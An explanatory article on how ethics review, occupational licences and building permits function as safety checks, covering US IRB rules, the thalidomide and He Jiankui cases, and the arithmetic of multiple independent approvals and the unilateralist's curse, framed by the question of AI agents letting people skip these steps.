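# Approval steps as safety checks: ethics review, licences and permits when AI agents let people act without them

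## How ethics review, licences and permits work

Many activities that could hurt someone need another person's approval before they begin. A scientist usually needs an ethics committee's approval to test a drug on volunteers. A doctor needs a licence from a state board before seeing patients, and a homeowner needs a permit from the local building department to add a storey. Legislatures and agencies created these requirements separately, over more than a century. Together they may work as a safety system, even though nobody designed them as one, because a dangerous plan often has to get past several people who could stop it.

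AI agents raise the question of how much safety these requirements provide. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software and online services to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A person can use one to draft a study plan, work through the medical literature or prepare structural drawings without hiring the professionals who must meet these requirements. The safeguards lost depend on what each requirement involves and whom it already covered. Ethics review in the United States, for example, does not cover a good deal of research on people.

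### Approval steps and gatekeepers

An approval step is a point at which an activity cannot go ahead, legally or in practice, until another person or body, called the gatekeeper, agrees. Approval steps are a form of prior review, which means checking an activity before it happens, but a prior review is an approval step only if the reviewer can refuse.

Registration fails that test. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, once registered a fictitious ethics board, and the federal office in charge accepted it. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that, according to officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the department did not check whether registrations were factual and lacked the staff to do so. Advice fails too, because a patient can ignore a second opinion. So does inspection, because an inspector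 may close a restaurant but the cook does not wait for the inspector before serving a meal. Liability applies after the harm, when a court awards damages or a prosecutor brings charges, so the threat restrains only people who foresee the harm, expect someone to trace it to them and have something to lose.

Some gatekeepers, such as an ethics board or a licensing authority, get their power from the law. Others, such as a laboratory that can make a sample, a pharmacist who has the drug or a vet who can give the injection, have power only because they control something the activity needs. The law may not require the laboratory to ask what the sample is for, but if it refuses to make it, the project stops. Journals and funders have similar power over research. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) notes that journal editors routinely ask for evidence of ethics review even where the researcher's institution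 does not require it, and that funders often make approval a condition of support.

A gatekeeper with only practical power can stop people only while they need the gatekeeper's help, and loses that power once a machine or a mail-order kit can provide the help instead. A legal duty to seek approval remains after that change, but somebody has to notice the breach and act on it. Doing an activity without the approval it once needed is a bypass, whether or not the law still requires the approval.

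### Where ethics boards came from

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on people before it starts. Most other countries call this body a research ethics committee. American IRBs owe their legal standing to the scandal over a syphilis study that the US Public Health Service began in 1932 with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama. To study the natural course of the disease, it enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis and some without. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but according to GAO, the researchers did not offer it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

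Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions applying for federal health grants or contracts for research on people to set up an IRB. The Act also created a national commission to work out ethical principles for such research. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named three: respect for persons, beneficence (protecting people from harm and seeking the best balance of benefit over risk) and justice. In practice these became informed consent, the weighing of risks against benefits, and the fair selection of subjects. In 1991 HHS and other agencies adopted a shared regulation in the same spirit, the Common Rule, which they revised substantially in 2017. Twenty federal departments and agencies now follow one version or the other, and the country has about 2,300 IRBs.

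### A study's path through an IRB

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a sleeping pill improves memory in people over seventy. Before enrolling anyone, the researcher sends the institutional review board (IRB) a protocol, the detailed plan of the study, along with the consent form. If the study runs at several US sites, a single IRB generally reviews it for all of them. The current text of the Common Rule, in the online federal regulations (eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*), requires a board to have at least five members, including at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in its review.

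The amount of scrutiny depends mostly on risk. If the researcher only wanted to send out an anonymous questionnaire, the study would be exempt. So would most research on ordinary teaching methods, many interview studies, and short harmless experiments such as having adults solve puzzles in a noisy room. Walch-Patterson (2020), in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, explains that the 2017 revision aimed partly to reduce the regulatory burden and free the boards' staff. Under federal guidance, someone other than the investigator should still decide whether a study is exempt, so an institution that follows the guidance keeps a kind of approval step even for surveys. The IRB must also do a limited review of a study's privacy arrangements if the study relies on certain exemptions to record answers that identify people.

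A study that took a small blood sample from healthy adults would usually get expedited review. This is available for research that is on a published federal list and carries no more than minimal risk, meaning the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. The chair or another experienced board member, acting alone, can approve the study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

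The sleeping-pill trial carries more than minimal risk, so it goes to the full board. A majority of the members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. However, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) report in *Chat-IRB* that some protocols undergo full review while very similar ones are classed as exempt or expedited.

To approve the trial, the board must find that the design keeps risks as low as sound research allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefit to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge. The selection of subjects must be fair. Each subject, or a legal representative, must give informed consent, and the researcher must document it, unless the rules permit a waiver. Where appropriate, the plan must also provide for monitoring the data for signs of danger and keeping the data confidential.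 Subjects who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children or prisoners, need additional safeguards. For the sleeping-pill trial, a board might require the researcher to exclude people whose other medicines interact with the pill, warn the remaining subjects about falls, and name someone to read the accident reports while the trial is running.

Under the Common Rule, the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. The review exists to protect the people in the study, so a board that thought the findings would be dangerous if misused would have no clear mandate to refuse on that ground.

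The board can approve the study, disapprove it, or require changes before approving it. If it disapproves the study, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond. University officials can still block an approved study, but they cannot let one go ahead without the board's approval. When a federal agency supports the research, the institution must also certify the approval to the agency before the work begins.

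After that, the researcher needs the board's agreement for any change to the study, except one that removes an immediate hazard to subjects. The full board reviews the trial at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. The revised Common Rule generally does not require this continuing review for studies on the expedited route, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still requires it for research under its own rules. The board may send someone to watch the consent process. It can suspend or end its approval if the researcher does not follow its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

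### Whom the US rules bind

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal department conducts, funds or regulates. Evans (2024) explains in *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* that it also covers institutions that have agreed to apply it to all their research, whoever funds it. The FDA has separate but similar rules for clinical investigations of the products it regulates, such as drugs and medical devices, and these also apply regardless of who funds the work.

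The Common Rule applies only to research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Someone who tries a supplement only to find out whether it helps their own sleep is not doing research in this sense. An experiment on a pet is also outside the rule because it has no human subject.

These limits leave out many private individuals. Rothstein and colleagues (2021), in *Unregulated Health Research Using Mobile Devices*, write that the federal rules do not cover independent researchers, citizen scientists, patients who direct their own studies and self-experimenters, because they neither receive federal money nor plan to seek FDA approval for a product. Any protection their subjects get is voluntary. Rothstein, Wilbanks and Brothers (2015), in *Citizen Science on Your Smartphone*, describe two health studies, one on Parkinson's disease and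 one on breast cancer survivors, in which professional scientists obtained informed consent and outside review although no law required either.

The exclusion is narrower for drugs and devices than that list implies. The FDA's rules, in eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards*, forbid anyone to start an investigation that requires prior submission to the agency unless an IRB has approved it. They also provide for a "sponsor-investigator", an individual who both initiates and conducts a study. The rules can therefore cover a private person who gives an unapproved drug to a few acquaintances as an experiment, even if that person doesn't intend to sell anything. Evans writes that the FDA's device rules can apply to research "conducted anywhere by anybody" if the use of the device poses significant risk to participants. She expects the agency to treat hobbyists who build their own brain scanners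 as manufacturers if they experiment on anyone but themselves. Such people can comply without belonging to a university, because the FDA allows an independent board to review the work of investigators who have no IRB of their own.

Experiments on oneself are harder to classify. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Genetic Self-Experimentation as Biomedical Research* (2019) discusses people who injected themselves with what they hoped would treat HIV or increase muscle growth, and says this could be described as human subjects research on oneself. Either way, the Common Rule does not apply without federal funding or an institution that has opted in.

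The sanctions also work better against companies than against individuals. The FDA can refuse to consider data from a study that no IRB reviewed, which is a serious threat to a firm that wants to sell a drug but doesn't affect a person who only wants to take it. The agency can also go to court, but Evans points out that it would struggle to police thousands of small manufacturers and researchers.

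Some states regulate research that the federal rules do not cover. Maryland requires any person who conducts research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even when those regulations would not otherwise apply (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*). An amateur trial in Baltimore therefore needs a review that the Common Rule alone would not require. The Maryland Attorney General can ask a court to stop unlawful studies. New York, Virginia, California and Illinois also have research laws, though *Mobile Research Applications and State Research Laws* (2021) argues that state laws could better protect people who join studies run by independent scientists and patients.

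Grohmann writes that Austrian law regulates ethics review for biomedical research but not for social science. The authorities enforce the biomedical rules strictly, while access to a committee in social science varies between institutions and sometimes between departments of the same one. Some Austrian social scientists want a review because journals and international partners expect one, but cannot find a committee to do it. Finland also treats medical research separately. *Actors involved in the regulation of clinical research* compared Finland with England, Canada and the United States and found detailed legislation on medical research only in Finland. In the other three countries, the rules varied with the place of the research or the funder.

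### Occupational licences and building permits

An occupational licence approves a person rather than a project. In the United States, a doctor must finish medical school, pass a national examination and complete supervised training before a state medical board grants a licence. The board can later suspend or revoke the licence for incompetence or misconduct, but it does not review each treatment or prescription in advance. Licensing relies instead on training and the fear of losing a livelihood to keep doctors careful. It also restricts patients, who cannot lawfully get a prescription drug without a licensed prescriber's order. Practising without a licence is an offence even if no patient is harmed, and in California the penalties include imprisonment and a fine of up to $10,000. But the offence is treating other people or posing as a doctor, so someone who follows a computer's advice about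 their own rash breaks no licensing law. California's statute also lets families give home remedies.

A building permit approves a particular piece of work. The owner or builder submits drawings, and an official checks them against the building code, which sets minimum standards for matters such as structural strength and escape from fire. Painting and other minor jobs need no permit. Under the International Building Code, a model that most US jurisdictions adapt, further approvals follow the permit. An inspector checks the foundations before the builder covers them and the framing before the walls are closed, and the builder may not go past either point without approval. A certificate of occupancy then allows people to move in. A homeowner who does all the work alone still needs the permit, because the requirement applies to the structure, whatever the builder's trade. Building without a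 permit can bring a stop-work order, a fine, or an order to open up finished walls or tear the work down. Sometimes the unpermitted work is discovered only years later, for example when a buyer's lawyer finds that a bedroom is missing from the city's records.

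## The safety functions an approval step can perform

An approval step can make an activity safer in at least nine ways. A gatekeeper may refuse permission, get a plan changed, discourage people from proposing it, slow it down, or bring in a judge who gains nothing from it. The application can create a record, give the authorities information about the activity, give the people at risk a say, and help earn the public's trust. Each function needs its own evidence, because a gatekeeper can perform one well and another not at all.

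### Refusal, revision and deterrence

Refusal protects people when a gatekeeper stops a project that would otherwise have hurt someone. If refusal is working, an independent expert should find the refused projects more dangerous than the approved ones. The refused projects should also stay stopped, rather than go to a more lenient board.

A gatekeeper can err by approving an activity that it should have stopped or changed (a false approval), or by stopping or delaying one that should have gone ahead (a false refusal). *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives a drug example of each. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, years after the FDA had approved it, because a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Beta-blockers, which reduce the load on the heart, reached American patients later than critics of the FDA think they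 should have.

A gatekeeper can also improve a project by making approval conditional on changes. To check whether the changes would protect anyone, one can compare the submitted plan with the plan that went ahead. A clearer warning might keep someone with a weak heart out of a trial, but some changes, such as correcting a reference number, protect nobody. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* reports that an Italian committee asked for revisions to 45.5% of 822 protocols between 2014 and 2018, mainly over legal and administrative points, patient information and consent, and privacy. According to *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*, that army's board required 190 changes to 134 of the 302 proposals it approved from 2013 to 2015. About a third of the changes concerned extra precautions for soldiers, who may find it hard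 to say no to a superior.

An approval step can deter people from applying at all, because those who expect a refusal may drop a dangerous plan or never write it down. Evidence of this would be riskier proposals appearing once the step was removed, or people reporting that they had given up a plan because of a review board. Relias Media's *Study: Schizophrenia researchers less likely to submit studies to IRBs* describes a survey that looked for such people. One hypothetical study in the survey would have compared a low-cost treatment with the usual care in a developing country, rather than with the usual care in a developed one. Among schizophrenia researchers, 64% would have declined to submit it, compared with 27% of depression researchers. In both groups, the most common reasons were ethical doubts and the difficulty of running the study, and wariness of the board mattered less. Most of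 these researchers might therefore have held back even without a board, although years of working under ethics review may have shaped their ethical doubts.

### Why refusal rates reveal little

Ethics committees refuse very few applications. The Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees research ethics committees in England, and its *Annual report* for 2023/24 gives the final outcomes for 608 drug trials that first received a provisional response. The committees eventually approved 94% of them and rejected 4%. An Italian committee rejected 2.4% of its protocols. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that the committee rejected none of 138 applications in five years.

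Committees send many applications back, which those figures don't show. The English committees initially gave a provisional opinion on 70% of the other applications they considered at full meetings, requiring the applicant to resolve an ethical issue or supply more information. The Kyrgyz committee attached recommendations to 43%.

Projects can also drop out of review without being refused. In 1994, according to *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees*, applicants withdrew 48 protocols before approval, while the committees rejected 16. The Israeli military board's 19 rejections don't include 13 badly flawed proposals that were removed at a preparatory stage before the board met. *Process error rates in general research applications* examined 586 applications to a committee at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa. The committee declined to approve 4% at first evaluation,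 but eventually dropped 28% from its agenda because the applicants never replied. Some of those applicants may have decided their project was a bad idea, while others may have lost interest or gone ahead without approval.

Carpenter and Ting's mathematical model helps explain why the worst proposals seldom reach a regulator. A firm knows more than the regulator about its product's quality, *x*. The firm gains *x* if the regulator approves the product, while the regulator gains only *x* − *k*, where *k* is the quality it requires. The firm can run trials with public results before it submits the product or gives up. Trials and submissions cost money.

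Suppose *k* is 0.32 and products are either promising or weak. The model treats the firm's private knowledge as if it came from earlier trials, say three successes in ten for a promising product and two in ten for a weak one. One more success raises the estimate for the promising product to 4/11, or 0.36, which is above *k*, but raises the estimate for the weak one only to 3/11, or 0.27. A firm whose trials keep failing gives up, so the regulator never sees the worst products. But a firm with a weak product and one success may submit it anyway, because its public trial record looks the same as that of a promising product. In Carpenter and Ting's analysis, the regulator can deter the worst submissions but cannot screen out those just below its standard.

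A refusal rate of 2% could come from a board so strict that nobody sends it a reckless plan, from a board that approves almost anything, or from a field in which few people want to do anything reckless. A high rate is no easier to interpret, since a board with unclear guidance will receive more bad applications and refuse more of them. Distinguishing these explanations requires other evidence, such as how boards respond to a test plan with deliberate flaws.

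### Delay, outside judgement and records

Review makes applicants wait. In 2025, UK committees took a median of 29 days for commercial studies and 28 for the rest, according to the HRA's *Research Ethics Committee review*. A wait protects people only if something useful happens during it, such as the applicant having second thoughts or new evidence arriving. Otherwise it just delays the work. The signs that a wait was useful would be applicants who changed or withdrew their plans unprompted, and decisions that depended on facts nobody had on the day of the application.

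People who want to do something are often poor judges of its risks, so an approval step can give that judgement to someone with no stake in the result. On its University of Pennsylvania page, a research consortium describes institutional review boards as intermediaries between researchers and participants, whose interests may conflict. An independent judge should sometimes disagree with applicants and find mistakes they missed. The judge should also be as strict with a professor who brings in large grants as with a student.

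An application also creates a record and names someone who is responsible for the project. After an accident, an investigator should be able to find out who was in charge, what they had promised and where they departed from it. Some of this information also appears in public registries. The HRA found that researchers had registered 92% of the UK clinical trials that committees approved in 2023.

Authorities learn what is going on only if someone collects the applications and reads them. They can then notice a pattern that no single applicant could see, such as the same side effect at four hospitals. If this function is working, an official can list everyone doing the activity and reach them quickly when something goes wrong.

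### A say for those affected, and public trust

An approval step can let the people who bear a risk, or someone who represents them, speak before the decision. SACHRP (2023), a federal advisory committee, suggests that an effective IRB may need appropriate representation of the communities it serves. In England, 24% of the 883 committee members in the HRA's annual report were members of the public who had never worked in healthcare or research. The HRA also sampled UK studies approved in 2023 and found that 74% reported involving patients or the public, though practice varied between types of research. These figures measure involvement, but not whether anything patients said changed a study's plans.

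Public trust is harder to classify. A review that people trust may persuade them to join a useful trial or take an effective drug. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models how this can happen. A regulator with a higher standard than the firm's leads the firm to run more experiments than it otherwise would. The results leave consumers less uncertain about the product, so they use it more, even if approval has done little or nothing to improve its average safety.

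People's trust in an approval step is therefore poor evidence by itself that the step protects them. If the gatekeeper is careless, trust makes people less safe because they stop checking for themselves. Trust improves safety when it depends on how good the review is, so that people become warier of a gatekeeper who has let them down.

### Holly Taylor's four outcomes

Holly Taylor, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, gave a shorter list at a federal webinar in October 2024. According to the summary in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), Taylor named four outcomes of interest for IRBs:

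- protecting participants and communities
- promoting socially valuable research
- fostering a culture of ethical concern at an institution
- promoting public trust in research, which Taylor called the "Holy Grail"

Taylor lists results, and most of the nine functions are ways to achieve them. Refusal, revision, delay and outside judgement all protect participants. A culture of ethical concern would prevent harm more reliably than deterrence, because people who share it drop a bad plan whether or not they expect to be caught. Promoting valuable research is not a safety function in the same sense, but it belongs in any assessment because a false refusal can also hurt people, such as patients waiting for a treatment. Record-keeping and informing the authorities have no direct counterpart among Taylor's four results, and they matter more to a national drug regulator than to one hospital's board.

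Taylor said that such outcomes are hard to measure because they can be subjective and amorphous. Luke Gelinas, who chairs an IRB at the review company Advarra, explained at the same event that counting injured participants does not solve the problem, because whether anyone is harmed depends partly on chance as well as on the quality of the review. He would instead ask whether the board, given what it knew, was justified in finding that the study met the legal criteria. This test does not cover dangers that the criteria leave out, such as misuse of the findings. SACHRP treats staff training as only a surrogate for effectiveness, partly because well-trained members can still have too much work.

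### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already available in much of the world and that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. FDA supervisors gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier, because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. In recollections published by the FDA, Kelsey describes a serious weakness in this approval step. A drug was approved automatically if 60 days passed without an objection, even if the reviewer had simply forgotten.

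Although Kelsey had no data showing that the drug was dangerous, Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* points out that the company had no convincing data on its safety. The FDA could declare an application incomplete, and each time the company sent more material, the 60 days began again. FDA historian John Swann says in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that this happened several times.

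A chemist and a pharmacologist also reviewed the application. Any of the three reviewers could hold it up, and all of them found deficiencies. The chemist, who read German, found mistakes in the company's translations, and Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She began to ask what the drug might do to a fetus over several months. The company had studied its use only in late pregnancy. Bren (2001) writes in the FDA's magazine that the company's representative telephoned, visited and complained to Kelsey's superiors, and that the company said it wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, its best season.

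In November 1961, reports from Germany linked thalidomide to babies born with severely deformed limbs. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application the following March. By then, according to the estimate Bren gives, the drug had deformed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

Delay worked here because the decisive evidence arrived fourteen months after the application, from doctors abroad who had discovered the harm in their own patients. If every country had waited, that evidence would have had to come from testing. Independent judgement also worked, since Kelsey was paid by the government and gained nothing from the drug's sales. However, she had not predicted the deformities, and she later described the agency's objections as largely theoretical. The company eventually withdrew its application, so a count of final refusals would not include this case.

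Two other functions failed while the application was pending. The company gave out more than 2.5 million tablets for what it called clinical trials. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that they went to over 1,200 doctors and about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of whom were pregnant. Kelsey had a list of only thirty or forty investigators. The FDA did not get the full list until April 1962, and many doctors had kept no records because the company had told them not to bother much. Kelsey recalled about seventeen affected births in the United States, roughly half of them involving tablets from overseas. Under the reforms that followed, companies had to send the FDA their plans and the names of their investigators before testing a drug on people, and investigators had to keep records.

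### He Jiankui's ethics approval

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them immune to HIV. The project appeared to have ethics approval. The Associated Press reported that a Shenzhen hospital had granted it, and *Criticism pours in on gene editing claim* (Wang and Yang, 2018) reported that an approval document was online. China's clinical trial registry named the same hospital. But the hospital denied any involvement. According to SABC News, its owner said that someone had probably forged the signatures and that the ethics committee had never met to discuss the project.

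Provincial investigators also concluded that the ethics papers were forged. According to their preliminary findings, reported in the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019), He used the papers to recruit eight couples in which the man had HIV. He also got round other rules by replacing the volunteers' blood test results with those of healthy people.

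If the committee never met, nobody independent could refuse the plan, question it or slow it down. A real committee would have had many grounds for objecting, starting with China's ban on editing embryos for reproduction. Chinese bioethicists writing for The Hastings Center add that He Jiankui did not tell the couples everything, asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement and promised each couple 280,000 renminbi, about $40,000. The bioethicists consider the payment an undue inducement. A committee could probably have spotted the payment and the secrecy by reading the papers the couples had to sign.

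The forged approval was still useful for recruitment because it gave the couples reason to believe that someone impartial had checked the experiment, and so less reason to ask questions themselves. The registry entry was also a poor record, because it named a hospital that denied responsibility. To find out whether a review took place, an outsider would have to look beyond the certificate for the minutes of a meeting, the names of those who attended and the changes they requested.

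### Functions that do not serve safety

Some functions of an approval step benefit the gatekeeper or people who already have approval. An institution may use ethics review to protect itself from lawsuits or official sanctions. Relias Media's *Social scientists take issue with IRB aversion to risk* describes interviews with twelve researchers, all of whom believed strongly in the boards' role in protecting people. Some suspected that boards were cautious because they feared one mistaken approval could harm research well beyond that study. A board protecting its institution may demand extra legal wording that helps the university in court but makes nobody safer. Self-protection can also improve safety, since a good way to avoid lawsuits is to avoid injuring people.

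Approval can also protect established businesses and professionals from competition. A licence requirement probably does this if it tests nothing relevant to safety or exempts everyone already in the trade. But approval may also harm newcomers without anyone intending it. In Carpenter and Ting's model, mistaken rejections fall mainly on smaller firms when development time is short and on larger firms when it is long.

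Fees can turn an approval step into a source of revenue. A city has to pay the people who check building plans, so it is reasonable to charge for a permit. But if the fee far exceeds the cost of checking the plans, or if the city collects it and nobody examines them, the permit functions largely as a tax. A homeowner who skips such a permit deprives the city of income but loses little protection.

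## Why several independent approvals can stop harm that one would miss

Three people at the FDA, including Frances Kelsey, reviewed the thalidomide application, and any of them could hold it up. Satisfying all three was harder for the company than satisfying Kelsey alone would have been, even though each could make mistakes. The other two added more safety if they didn't tend to make the same mistakes as Kelsey.

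### Approvals in series

People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how the way an organisation combines their judgements affects how often it makes each mistake. It compares two extreme cases. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone in a chain approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project alone.

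When an activity must pass several approval steps in turn, as in a hierarchy, any one of them can stop it. Suppose that a harmful project has a 0.3 chance of passing any one check and a good project has a 0.9 chance. If the checks are independent, meaning that one gatekeeper's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to err, the probabilities multiply. A harmful project passes three checks with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, and a good one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

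The same three gatekeepers produce very different results under other rules:

| Rule | Harmful projects that go ahead | Good projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 90% |
| Three independent checks, all must approve | 2.7% | 72.9% |
| Three independent checks, two must approve | 21.6% | 97.2% |
| Three independent checks, any one can approve | 65.7% | 99.9% |
| Three checks that always agree | 30% | 90% |

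Requiring all three of these gatekeepers to approve lets through fewer than 3 harmful projects in 100, even though none of them is very good alone. It also blocks more than a quarter of the good projects. A majority vote stops more harmful projects and approves more good ones than a single check does, but it still lets through about one harmful project in five.

Whether another check is worth having depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are harmful. The first check stops 70 harmful projects and 90 good ones, or 1.3 good projects for each harmful one. The second stops 21 more harmful projects and 81 more good ones, or about 4 good projects for each harmful one. The ratio is nearly 12 for the third check and would be about 35 for a fourth. The third check therefore makes sense only if the damage from a harmful project is at least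 roughly twelve times the benefit of a good one, which is plausible for a new drug but unlikely for a garden shed. Reviewers also cost money, and *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best number of evaluators by weighing both kinds of error against that cost.

These figures also hold only if a refusal is final. If applicants can take a refused project to a second board and then a third, they need only one approval. The boards then form a polyarchy, and a harmful project's chance of approval rises to 65.7%, so adding boards in this way makes the public less safe.

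Each gatekeeper must also check for the danger in question. Suppose a study needs approval from an ethics board, a hospital pharmacist and a radiation safety officer, and its real danger is a drug interaction that only the pharmacist checks for. The other two will approve the study however carefully they work, so it still has a 30% chance of passing. A long list of approvals can therefore give little protection against a particular harm, and may give none against a danger that no gatekeeper is responsible for checking, such as the long-range effects of research findings, which the Common Rule excludes from IRB review.

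Real checks usually fall between complete independence and complete agreement. Suppose that in one case out of ten something makes all three gatekeepers reach the same verdict, and that they judge independently in the other nine. The chance that a harmful project passes is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.027, or 5.4%, which is twice the figure for independent checks. If their verdicts are linked in one case out of four, the chance is 9.5%, slightly worse than the 9% for two independent checks, so a modest overlap can cancel the benefit of a third approval.

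### Swiss cheese and common-cause failure

Safety specialists often picture layered safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes each defence as a slice with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because another slice covers it. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people who deal directly with the patient or the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that managers, designers and rule-writers build into the system, such as understaffing or an unworkable procedure, and they can lie dormant for years. In drug approval, a tired reviewer who misreads a dose commits an active failure. The FDA's old 60-day rule was a latent condition, because it did no damage until a reviewer forgot to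 object to a dangerous drug.

People interpret the popular Swiss cheese image differently. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, questioned 85 volunteers, mostly healthcare quality specialists, who said they knew the model well. When asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although both answers fit the model. The image also doesn't show how often the holes line up, and the series calculation depends on that frequency.

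In practice the holes may line up more often than the Swiss cheese drawing implies. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Hospitals guard against it by labelling X-rays, having the surgeon mark the site when first meeting the patient, and checking the mark against the records in the operating room. In an emergency all three checks can fail if a hurried technician mislabels the X-ray, the patient is unconscious, and the surgeon first sees the patient on the operating table.

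When several checks fail together because they share a weakness, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, a 2018 report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists design, manufacturer, testing, maintenance and environment among the things that backup components may have in common. Even a small overlap can greatly raise the chance that every backup fails. Suppose a plant has ten backup pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if one pump failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables every pump, the chance is about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, and adding an eleventh pump would barely change it.

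It is also hard to show that checks do not share a weakness. When a component fails, plant operators often argue that the failure was isolated because the backup passed a test or contains different small parts. The NRC does not accept that a successful test removes the danger. If poor maintenance caused one generator to fail, the others could fail too, because the same programme maintains them. Similarly, one good decision by a second approval board does not show that it lacks the first board's blind spots.

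Gatekeepers can share weaknesses if they have the same training, follow the same guidance or fear the same lawsuit. Reason observes that the same circumstances can lead to similar errors whoever is involved, so replacing one overworked reviewer with another may not help. Disagreement between IRBs over similar studies suggests that their errors are not all shared, though it also means some of the boards are wrong.

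Separate reviewers can often miss the same problem because they rely on the same application. The FDA's three thalidomide reviewers all depended largely on what the company sent them. Anyone who relied on He Jiankui's forged ethics approval was trusting a review that apparently never took place. A second gatekeeper who treats the first one's approval as proof of safety adds no independent judgement. Reviewers who consult the same AI model could also share its mistakes.

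### The unilateralist's curse

Removing an approval step changes who decides. If any one of a hundred laboratories can release a modified organism into the wild, it stays contained only if all hundred hold back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each of many actors can go ahead alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

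The arithmetic is that of the polyarchy. Suppose the release would do more harm than good, and each laboratory has a probability *p* of wrongly believing otherwise. The chance that one laboratory holds back is 1 − *p*. If *N* laboratories judge independently, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

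If each of 100 laboratories is independently right 99% of the time (*p* = 0.01, *N* = 100), the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At the same error rate, the chance is just under 10% with ten laboratories and over 99% with five hundred.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from the errors people make in estimating a project's value. The true value, *V*, is negative for a harmful project. Each actor's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten.

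Harm can occur in this model even though the actors are neither selfish nor reckless and their estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate, not the average, determines what happens. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who has most overvalued the item. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

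People can counteract the curse by sharing what they know, by voting, or by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, each of two actors should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value at 0.54 or more, and each of four only if they estimate it at 1 or more. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference the following year.

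They can also let one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, because height has nothing to do with optimism. A gatekeeper can therefore make the public safer than if applicants decided for themselves, even if its judgement is no better than theirs. If a gatekeeper with the same 1% error rate decided once for all hundred laboratories, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 63% to 1%.

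Separate checks on each laboratory also help, though less at first. Suppose every laboratory that wants to go ahead must pass its own check, and has the same 0.3 chance of passing as before. The chance of a wrongful release somewhere then falls from 63% to 26%. With three independent checks per laboratory, it falls to 2.7%.

The curse matters most when a single act affects everybody and nobody can reverse it, and much less when people risk only themselves. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of wrongly taking a dangerous supplement, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, but on average only one person takes it and the other ninety-nine are unharmed. Many activities that need approval, such as adding a storey to a house, lie between these cases because they endanger a few neighbours or customers.

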